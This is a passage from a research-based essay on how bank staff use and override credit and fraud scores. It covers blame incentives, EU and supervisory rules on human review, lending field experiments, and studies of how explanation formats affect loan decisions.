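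| Understanding of the system | Staff who know its limits can judge better when to question it |
| Incentives | Targets for loan volume can encourage risk, and rewards for accurate forecasts can encourage caution |
| Error culture | Staff who fear serious consequences may check for longer and override less |
| Experience | Analysts know where to look, but routine can turn into bias |
| View of the profession | Staff who see expertise as superior trust themselves more, and those who see the system as more objective defer to it |

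Most interviewees described human expertise as central and superior, while others preferred what they saw as the system's greater objectivity. The researchers think loan officers' view of their profession is changing, partly because of automation.

They list seven more factors on the technical side: data quality, the transparency and design of the interface, supervision of the system, whether the system uses rules or statistics, how it passes on special cases, the complexity of the decision, and how the bank deals with the system's errors. Outside pressures such as staff shortages and the law also limit what employees can do. The format of an explanation is mainly a matter of interface design, though it could also improve staff's understanding of the system.

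However, the researchers didn't estimate how much each factor on the list changes decisions, so one good explanation could still matter more than several of the other factors combined.

### How blame can prevent an override

Marta's application can illustrate error culture. Her bank recommends approval if the risk of default is no more than 15%. Suppose her officer gains 3 points of standing with his manager for each loan a customer repays and loses 17 for each default. He then breaks even at a 15% risk, the bank's own limit, because 0.85 × 3 equals 0.15 × 17.

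Now suppose that his manager blames him twice as much for a default if he had overridden a recommendation to decline. The officer breaks even when

(1 − d) × 3 = d × 34

where d is the risk of default. This gives 3/37, or about 8%. If the paperwork for an override costs him another point, the limit falls to 2/37, or about 5%. After the phone call, he might conclude that Marta's real risk is 10%. He would approve her loan under the first arrangement and refuse it under the other two, although the score, the explanation and his opinion of the model are the same in all three.

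Staff are less likely to be blamed for wrongly refusing someone the system would approve than for wrongly approving someone it would refuse, because a mistaken refusal seldom comes to light. If a bank punishes visible mistakes, its staff may therefore override the system often to refuse people and rarely to approve them, even if they are equally good at both.

These numbers are invented. The interviews provide no real ones, but they make it plausible that fear of blame discourages staff from overriding scores. Züger and colleagues also object to making employees liable for automated decisions they have no means to influence. An adviser with no discretion over a red light, for example, could easily be blamed for a bad decision but could do little to prevent it.

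### What European law expects of a human reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect a person. Firms have sometimes responded by adding an employee to the process as a formality. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the credit bureau Schufa. Under the ruling, a bureau's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Züger and colleagues take this to mean that a process in which an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation still counts as automated.

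On that reading, the adviser who relays a red light gives little support to the bank's claim that people make its decisions, while the analyst who spends half a day on a yellow case gives much more. The ruling sets no minimum review time or override rate, so a bank would have to show that its reviewers really can reach a different decision.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives applicants a more direct way to reach a person. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), applicants can request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can get a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, express their own view, and ask for a review of the decision. If his loan falls under the directive, the man with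 the severance pay could use this right to explain his plans. The employee who answers him would need to understand the system well, which may be difficult for staff who don't know whether it is AI.

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override the output, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud do not, so these duties don't apply to a fraud analyst's employer when the analyst uses a fraud score.

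Lenders don't have to comply with them yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the date for high-risk systems such as credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment also softened the duty to make sure staff know enough about AI, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. That duty had applied since February 2025.

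The German traffic lights may fall outside the Act even after December 2027, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people. But the bureau's score, which feeds into the light, may well count as AI. Without having been told any of this, an adviser who calls the whole system AI could be partly right.

### How bank supervisors treat overrides

In April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Unlike the earlier guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't mention overrides. It excludes generative AI and also deterministic rule-based processes, so it would not cover a system like the German one. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

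On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In it, the OCC (1997) had told banks to review how overrides performed and listed "excessive overrides" among the ways banks misused scoring models.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) is stricter. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to limit how often and how far staff depart from a model, and each override needs a written justification and approval at the right level. Banks must recalibrate or replace a model that staff override frequently and by large amounts. Frequent overrides could mean that banks are misusing their models, as the OCC had assumed, or that the model is unfit, as the CBUAE assumes.

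A limit on overrides also gives an officer who is close to it a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation. A Central Bank of Bahrain rule dated April 2008 requires banks to collect more useful information. They must identify who approves overrides of a model's rating and separately track how the overridden cases perform. A bank that did this for each officer could start to tell Ruiz from Becker, at least for the loans it grants.

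### How much the interviews can support

The German study is a good source on who is allowed to decide what, because banks set these permissions and people in several positions can describe them. The study is much weaker on how staff use their freedom, since the researchers did not watch employees at work, count overrides or follow the loans. An analyst may sincerely say that people make the decisions and still agree with the rating almost every time.

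The most vivid examples also come from very few people. *Crediting Humans* attributes the parental-leave story to an "internal banking expert" and the severance story to a "business customer advisor", so a reader would probably assume that they are two people. In the practice report, Züger and colleagues attribute both stories to the same adviser at HypoVereinsbank. He also supplied the story about the industry with a past default, the complaint about missing text fields, and the remark that the system was probably AI. He advises business customers, whereas the study is about consumer loans.

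The paper refers to front-desk advisers who described manual workarounds in several interviews. But the published list of interviewees includes only one bank employee whose job title indicates that he advises customers. Most of the other interviewees who worked for lenders were managers or specialists in risk, data or products. The study's findings about front-line staff are therefore largely based on what other people think they do.

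Advisers may also remember successful exceptions more readily. An adviser is likely to remember the couple he helped, and less likely to hear about a customer he could have helped in the same way but didn't think to. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cover a small part of the industry and that other banks may work differently.

### Why authority and explanations may need each other

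People who favour explanations can accept most of this and reply that authority is of little use to staff who can't tell when to use it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues think explanations can help them tell. In the severance case, with only a red light, the adviser would have to guess what had gone wrong. If the screen also showed "no current income", she would know what the system had missed and could ask for a manual review.

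Studies of explanations could then reach opposite conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that five of 100 customers with a red light are special cases who deserve a loan. At one bank, advisers can't send cases for manual review, so they correct none of these five mistakes, with or without reasons on the screen. At a second bank, advisers can request a review, and they might correct two mistakes without reasons and four with them. Researchers would correctly find that explanations make no difference at the first bank and double the number of mistakes corrected at the second.

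The earlier experiments show that what appears on the screen also matters, so roles don't fully decide how staff use a score. The 50% band helped loan specialists, and explanations helped the microlender's evaluators when they had a long file, without any change in anyone's authority. Authority alone doesn't make explanations useful, since the fraud analysts had plenty of it and gained nothing measurable from explanations.

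A bank could test how explanations and access to manual review work together by making review easy to request in some branches and difficult in others, and showing reasons for the score in half the branches in each group. It would need to record which cases staff sent for review and what information they had that the system lacked. If they had no useful extra information, easier access to review would mostly give them more chances to make mistakes.

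## Do staff know anything the model does not?

Marta's officer learned about the failed standing order from a phone call, and the bank's system has no field for it. If officers often learn things like this, overrides can improve on the score, and a bank should give officers both the authority to override and a screen that helps them decide when to do so. If officers seldom do, they can't improve on an accurate score by overriding it, and encouraging them to try will probably cost money. The four views partly rest on different guesses about how often officers learn such things. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their bands on loan specialists who had nothing to add to the AI's score, while the microlender's evaluators did best when they saw about 70 items of information.

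Extra information is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose Marta's bank gains 3 points when a borrower repays and loses 17 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a 15% risk. It has 100 applicants with a 20% risk and would refuse them all. Officers phone them and learn something reassuring about 30, of whom only 3 would default. Approving those 30 earns 27 × 3 − 3 × 17 = 30 points. If the calls instead separate applicants with an 18% risk from those with a 22% risk, the information is accurate, but the bank should still refuse everyone because both risks are above 15%.

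An officer could also improve on the score without any information of his own, by reading the same file better than the model does.

### Holding the score fixed

To check whether officers know something the score misses, a bank can take applicants with the same score and see whether those the officer preferred repaid more often. To find out whether this knowledge makes money, the bank has to let some staff override the score, require others to follow it, and compare the results. Comparing officers who don't see the score with a model working alone instead tests whether the bank could replace its staff. Officers could do much worse than the model in that comparison and still improve on the score when they have it.

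The missing outcomes of refused applicants, known as the selective labels problem, affect every version of the test.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |
| Model recommends refusal | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |

A missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison when the officer and the model both refuse an applicant, because they agree. It is a problem when the officer refuses an applicant the model would approve, because the records can't show whether the officer was right.

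If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, differences in the officers' strictness can show how some refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar applicants. One approves 80, of whom 8 default, and the other approves 60, of whom 4 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the 4 extra defaults. That is a default rate of 20%, so the strict officer was right to refuse them as a group. The method gives no information about applicants whom both officers refuse.

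### A slider for half the lenders

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closest to the ideal test. Their lenders were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers used the Credit2B platform, whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other lenders still received the same scores but had no slider.

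Most lenders used the platform's recommendation in the paperwork for approving a monthly loan, and some let staff depart from it only slightly or not at all. Moving the slider changed the figure in the credit report, so staff could depart from the model and still have the document they needed. The experiment therefore made it easier for staff to depart from the model but did not change what they knew about their customers.

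Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores. Even so, Costello and colleagues found that payment defaults fell 13% more among these lenders' customers than among the other lenders' customers. The chance that a debt went to a collection agency also fell more. Lending less doesn't explain these results, because the lenders with the slider didn't change their total lending.

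The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones with accounts, lenders did about equally well with and without the slider. The platform collects unconventional data as well as financial statements, so its model may already cover most of what a supplier knows about these more visible companies.

Two further results suggest that staff were using private knowledge. They were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most. Different lenders also adjusted the same customer's limit by very different amounts, which is hard to explain if they were all reacting to the same public news. Some of that variation could be guesswork, but the adjustments also reduced late payments, which guesswork would not have done.

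Discretion didn't always lower risk. Payment got worse with the slider among customers with many competing suppliers. Lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so they may have accepted slower payment in return for sales. That choice would count as a mistake under a model trained only to predict late payment.

In the experiment, a "default" meant only that a debt became up to 30 days late, and the researchers followed payments for just two months. Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compared lenders with more and less discretion. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

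Selective labels are a smaller problem here than in most lending, because staff mainly decided how much credit to give, and a customer with a reduced limit still has a payment record. For refusals, the researchers assumed that a customer who disappeared from the data after the slider was introduced had asked for credit and been turned down. Including these customers made the results slightly larger. But some had probably ordered nothing that month, and nobody knows whether the rest would have paid.

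### Car loans by underwriter or equation

In a much larger experiment, a leading American car lender randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or an automated system that made the whole decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting.

These are relative differences. In conference slides, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that the underwriters' profit was 26.4% of the money invested and the automated system's was 2.7 percentage points higher. The system's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies about 21.9%, compared with about 23.5% for the underwriters. Its interest rates were also about 0.44 points higher.

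In this experiment, underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans. Their results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the system's stayed fairly stable. The researchers counted a loan as complex if forecasts of default for similar loans typically had large errors. Underwriters therefore fell furthest behind in difficult cases, where defenders of human review often say it is most useful.

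Some of the difference between the underwriters and the automated system came from incentives. Several lenders bid for each loan and the car dealer picks one, so a low interest rate helps an underwriter win. The lender required a higher rate and a special exception when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters made unusually many loans just below that limit. Among those loans, the automated system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters', and its profit advantage grew to 27.9%.

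In a discussion of the paper, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. She asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If so, the poor results on complex loans may partly reflect underwriters' pay incentives rather than their ability to judge risk.

The experiment did not test whether staff can improve on a score, because the underwriters had not seen one. As Jansen and colleagues explain in an online appendix, underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The automated system put the same kinds of risk factors into a regression equation, so it could set different rates for two borrowers whom the guidelines put in the same tier. An underwriter who had seen the equation's result might have done better than the equation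 alone or an underwriter using only the guidelines.

Random assignment gave the two groups a similar mix of applicants, but the researchers lacked data on rejected applicants. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, or 7%. The profit and default figures cover only those loans, which the lender had approved and the dealer had chosen. Indarte would have liked to see the rejected applicants' characteristics, to confirm that the two groups started out alike.

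She also wonders whether automation would do worse where soft information matters more, and suggests small-business lending as an example.

### What officers learn from small businesses

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) shows that loan officers can use recorded data less well than a model and still have information the model lacks. The study examined more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015, when the lender had no scoring algorithm. Officers saw a file of recorded data and phoned the borrower. Their main decision was how much to lend. Liu trained a model on the recorded data alone and calculated that giving larger loans to the borrowers it rated safest would have raised profit by at least 38%. The model found 147 useful variables, while individual officers used between 25 and 56.

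Liu then isolated the part of each officer's decisions that the recorded data could not explain, and found that it strongly predicted how loans turned out. Officers overreacted to striking bad news in the accounts, such as a large drop in cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. But the same news led them to gather more soft information. A bank that replaced these officers with the model would have made better use of the recorded data but lost the information they gathered by phone.

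*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies another Chinese lender, where officers do see an AI's recommendation. The lender tried full automation from 2021 until mid-2023, when it brought officers back. Its AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and its amount, interest rate and term. A randomly assigned officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

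The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI's recommendations. The officers did worse than the AI on about 43% of the loans.

On average, the officers set credit limits 27% higher than the AI's, with lower interest rates and longer terms. In 61% of the sample, they had approved an applicant the AI recommended refusing. The lender pursues late payers persistently, China has no personal bankruptcy, and very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal. In those conditions, lending more to almost anyone would tend to raise profit, so the average gain in profit is weak evidence that officers knew whom to trust.

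### When officers added more, and when less

The differences between loans are more informative. Officers must write down their reasons, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to find soft information in these notes. They also looked for signs of fatigue, poor incentives and reluctance to use the AI (often called algorithm aversion). The table converts their estimates into yuan per 100,000 lent.

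| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family willing to support the borrower | 12.7% | +460 |
| Explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Referral from a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1,470 |
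| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Approval in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −230 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5.0% | −380 |

The soft information is much like what Marta's officer heard. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished, but a model's data might include only the growing debt.

The incentive results fit the car-lending experiment. The lender displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes to the AI's recommendations. The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Chen and colleagues assume that officers should defer to the AI when a borrower has several loans, because it handles complicated data better. They also assume that an officer who asks for documents the AI has already processed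 distrusts it, but an officer might also ask for a bank statement because something in the meeting sounded wrong.

The estimated profit under the AI's recommendations has a serious weakness because it assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. In a discussion of the paper, Liu objects that this hides the worst mistakes. If an officer lends 200,000 yuan where the AI recommended 100,000, and the borrower can't repay the larger amount, the calculation treats the smaller loan as a default too.

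The assumption could also exaggerate the value of soft information. An officer who hears that a borrower's family will help probably lends more, and in this calculation lending more usually means more profit. When Chen and colleagues removed most of the effect of different credit limits, only two of their five measures of soft information remained significant. All three measures of poor incentives remained significant, so the evidence that incentives matter is stronger.

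Selective labels add to the problem, because the lender may not keep data on applicants it rejects. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't affect their conclusions, since the lender told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI would approve. Liu asks how often this happens. He would have little concern below 5% of cases, but would want much stronger caveats at 20% to 30%. He also expects the missing data to make soft information look more valuable than it is, because the notes mostly record good news about people officers had decided to approve.

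In July 2024, the lender began giving equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many went bad when it judged their performance. Good news about a borrower's family or business then added more to profit, and shared origins no longer did measurable harm. But pressure from colleagues, signs of algorithm aversion and fatigue all became more damaging. Officers who worry more about bad loans may rely more on their own judgement, even when the AI's is better. The lender also separated its approval and sales departments at about the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

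### Reviewers who see the same data

*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) examines whether staff contributed anything at LendingClub, an American online lending platform. An algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and the platform then randomly selected some borrowers for staff to verify, even if those borrowers didn't require verification. Using data from 2007 to 2020, the paper compares borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, some of whom had gone through verification.

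Borrowers who went through human review paid significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. But a higher rate can itself cause default, which would make the reviewers seem better at detecting risk than they were. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to the platform's funding to separate the two explanations, and concluded that reviewers had mainly detected existing risk.

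They believe that reviewers had the same information as the algorithm and processed it differently. But reviewers verify what borrowers report, such as income and employment, and a reviewer who sees a payslip that doesn't match the application has learned something new. The result is good evidence that review added information, but weaker evidence that people read the same file better than a model. Reviewers may also have raised some rates to be safe, so better prediction doesn't guarantee better prices.

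Studying interest rates avoids having to judge approvals, but if verification led some applicants to drop out, the study can't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave bankers only the seven facts about each loan that the AI also had, including the loan's purpose and the borrower's income. The 27 bankers, at a large German savings bank, advised on whether customers should invest in personal loans from an online platform. Each judged ten loans, drawn from a set of 24, before and after seeing the AI's risk rating, and had the final say. Two of each banker's recommendations, chosen at random, paid €10 if correct.

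The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the bankers are unlikely to have improved much on the AI. They differed from the AI in 30% of cases, or about 81 of 270. Given the 3-point gap, they must have been right in roughly 36 of those cases and wrong in 45. The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so some of these differences may come from how they weighed risk against return.

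All 24 loans had already ended, so Yang and colleagues could check every recommendation against the outcome, including advice not to invest. This avoids selective labels within the experiment, though the sample still excludes people the platform had refused. In a later stage, the bank's customers followed the advice more closely when they heard that a banker had worked with the AI. A bank might therefore have a commercial reason to involve staff even if they don't make the advice more accurate.

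### Where extra knowledge is likely

These studies suggest that staff can add information the model lacks when they deal with the borrower directly and little public information about the borrower is available. Trade creditors and small-business loan officers fit that description better than someone reviewing a standard consumer file. However, direct contact isn't enough if staff benefit from approving the loan regardless of what they learn.

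Lenders' choices and applicants' use of AI both affect how much staff know. *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* finds that banks that use more AI lend significantly more to distant borrowers, about whom they have less soft information. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) finds that ChatGPT reduces the soft information in online loan applications, which is consistent with the microlending experiment on applications written with language models.

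A trial under way in commercial banking could test whether loan officers know anything that current AI does not. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is the registered plan for the trial, which covers 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers get no assistant, and the rest get one of two versions of an assistant built from general AI models and the bank's past lending data. The period of use was due to end on 30 September 2026, and the trial runs until 30 September 2027. It has not yet reported results.

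The researchers plan to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision. They could then check whether officers' opinions predict repayment among applicants whom the AI rates equally. Their main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so they still won't see whether refused applicants would have repaid.

A bank could learn whether its officers' refusals are any good by granting every loan, but it could limit the cost by approving only a small random sample of the applicants on whom officers and the AI disagree. At Marta's bank, approving 100 applicants with a 20% risk of default would earn 240 points from those who repay and lose 340 on those who default. The net cost of 100 points is about the same as six defaults, which may be a reasonable price for this information.

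## Which explanation format works best?

An officer may know something the model doesn't, and the way the screen presents the model's reasons could make it easier or harder to see where that knowledge applies. A good test would give loan officers the same files and the same model, vary only the format, and record how often they followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong. Few studies have compared text with charts, or attributions with counterfactuals, among people who assess loans or payments for a living. The experiments with fraud analysts compared three ways of calculating reasons but showed them all in much the same red and green list, and the microlender's evaluators saw either reasons or no reasons.

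Most of the closest available evidence comes from members of the public. Some studies measure which explanations people like or trust, and this may have little to do with how well they decide. If the model in a study was never wrong, the most persuasive format will look like the best one because agreeing with the model was always correct.

### What analysts and experts say about charts

The closest thing to a comparison with staff comes from a working system for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), the analysts at first saw a probability and a SHAP waterfall plot, a chart in which each bar shows how much a feature raises or lowers the score. They found the plots slow to read because they had to know what the model's features meant. One bar was labelled "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", with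 the value +0.34. The developers then added summaries by a language model, which might describe the same feature as a sudden spike in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. Analysts reported that the summaries helped them form a first opinion of an alert more quickly.

This is product feedback about speed, not accuracy. The summaries also replaced both the chart and the cryptic labels, so a chart with a clearer label, such as "money received this week compared with the past six months", might have saved just as much time.

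*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should offer under European data protection law. Several had trouble with the SHAP plot. One called it too difficult, and another suggested that the average consumer would probably understand plain text better. For loan officers, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) proposed showing how past borrowers who resemble the applicant repaid. Davis and colleagues later suggested something similar. The idea is sensible, but it is based on what designers think officers need.

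### Loan decisions by members of the public

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared explanation formats in a loan-approval game. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with added context, and 4.22 when participants could query the system and explore counterfactuals.

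Only 15 people took part, so each format had about four. Given how much the ratings varied, an average of four people will typically be off by about 0.3, nearly as much as the gap between one explanation format and the next. Participants also used two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. The averages combine both systems, so they can't show whether a format helped people trust the better one more. Sunny notes that participants accepted even the poor system more readily if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which should worry a bank.

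*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured decisions in a larger experiment. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations. The other four groups could explore the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, counterfactuals and a what-if tool, each through a different interface: a dashboard, a chat with fixed buttons, a version of that chat that steered people back to their own main reasons, or a free conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4.

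| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat about their own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

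All four interfaces made people more likely to agree with the AI and more likely to abandon a correct answer. The benefits and harm roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Only the chat with buttons significantly increased how often people accepted good advice. People using the GPT-4 chat abandoned correct answers most often, significantly more often than those using the dashboard. They were also the worst at naming the features that had most influenced the model, and they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations.

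The AI was wrong on only three applications, so each person had at most three chances to resist bad advice. He et al. also added the GPT-4 version as a follow-up, outside their registered plan. Still, a fall from 57% to 11% is very large. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored a system think they understand it better than they do. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one could easily be more convincing.

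Another format shows the expected result of each choice instead of reasons for the score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of this format with 121 members of the public. Some participants saw how much money they could expect to make or lose by lending. The AI was wrong about 4 of 12 loans. Participants followed its wrong advice 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with feature importance and 70.9% with expected profits. The increase with expected profits was not statistically significant, and it came mainly from cases where the predicted result was a loss. The feature-importance scores were the same for every applicant, so they were unlikely to have helped anyone find a mistake in a particular file.

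### Counterfactuals with a range

Marta's counterfactual gives one alternative, debt payments at 30% of her income instead of 42%. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 25% to 30%, which reveals a little more about how the model behaves. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of counterfactual with SHAP scores and with no explanation. The 236 participants, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, estimated Dutch house prices.

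Participants first estimated 20 house prices after seeing the AI's prediction and, except in one comparison group, an explanation. Only those who saw ranges were significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. Participants later chose 30 times whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Only the group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation, and only when they could see all ten features of the house. When the researchers hid three features, every group left most of the estimates to the AI, and the explanations made no significant difference.

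Röber and colleagues' results don't quite support their description of ranges as clearly superior. Ranges beat no explanation, while single counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), and the differences between the explanation types were not significant. The estimated improvements, in units of the natural variation in people's errors, were 0.164 for ranges and 0.123 for single counterfactuals, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

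It is also unclear whether relying more on the model helped participants. They tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so using the model for more estimates was probably sensible on average. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the study can't show whether ranges would help people notice a bad prediction. It also did not cover situations like that of Marta's officer, who has more information than the model.

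A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the result. For example, a loan officer might read that an applicant would have been refused even with a higher income. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants chose which of two versions would be more useful feedback for the customer. One was a bare statement like this, and the other added a second, hidden feature to explain why the result would stay the same. Participants picked the fuller version in 69% of choices about approved loans and 80% about refused ones. They did not make loan decisions with either version.

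### The same advice as a chart, rules or text

These studies mostly varied what the explanation contained. Isolating the effect of format requires presenting the same content in different ways. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, using a virtual egg cooker. Their 213 online volunteers adjusted settings such as the egg's mass and starting temperature to produce a soft-boiled egg. An AI suggested settings, which always needed some correction. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

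Success rose from 29% to 54%, with no significant difference between the three formats in success, understanding or trust. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because everyone did the eggs without explanations first and had five attempts at each. The evidence that format makes no difference is also weaker than the title suggests, because with 71 people per format, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

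The explanations also gave participants new and useful information about which settings to change, and the rules and text included the range to try. A feature attribution gives a loan officer no such direct guidance, so the officer has to work out what to do with it.

An earlier comparison in credit scoring, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), did find an advantage for text. On some questions, people who read stories generated from SHAP values understood the model's decision better than people who saw SHAP plots. The largest difference was 50%. However, six respondents saw little added value because the plot and table already contained the same information, and five warned that the stories contained assumptions that might be false.

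The two results are compatible if text mainly helps people who can't read the chart. Anyone can follow a bar marked "don't change this setting", but a SHAP plot is hard to read without some training. The analysts who looked for money mules had the same difficulty. A bank whose officers read attributions every day might therefore gain less from text than a study of newcomers would suggest.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's four explanations

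*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest experiment, run by researchers at the University of Warwick and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator. They tested 8,860 UK adults, who were consumers rather than bank staff. Participants imagined making five credit card applications. For each one, they read a message from the lender and decided whether to accept or challenge the outcome. They earned money for correct answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

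Everyone saw the same applicants and outcomes, but the researchers assigned each person at random to one of four explanations:

- **All available data.** Six facts about the applicant, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact.
- **Features used.** Only the facts that the algorithm had considered, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application.
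- **Data and features.** The facts the algorithm had considered, with their importance, direction, source and average.
- **Data, features and rule.** The same again, plus the exact rule. In one approval, the rule was to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

Two of the five decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal. The other three were mistaken refusals. In one, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing two entries. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's logic. It refused someone earning £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone, and it refused someone else without considering their £280,000 income. To challenge these, participants had to decide for themselves that the algorithm was using the wrong criteria.

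| Share who judged the decision correctly | All available data | Features used | Data and features | Data, features and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

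Showing people the features the algorithm had used made them only about 2 percentage points better at spotting incorrect data, and considerably worse at spotting faulty logic. Adding the rule made them even worse at this. Only 31% of those who also saw the rule challenged the decision that ignored the applicant's income, compared with 51% of those who saw all the available data.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. They also suggest that a shorter list may make a wrong entry easier to spot. They present both ideas as hypotheses because they did not design the experiment to test them.

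The wording may have contributed too. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that only the message with all the data warned readers that the algorithm did not always consider everything in the table. Some people may have challenged the last decision because this warning made them wonder what the algorithm had left out. If so, a bank could add the warning to any format.

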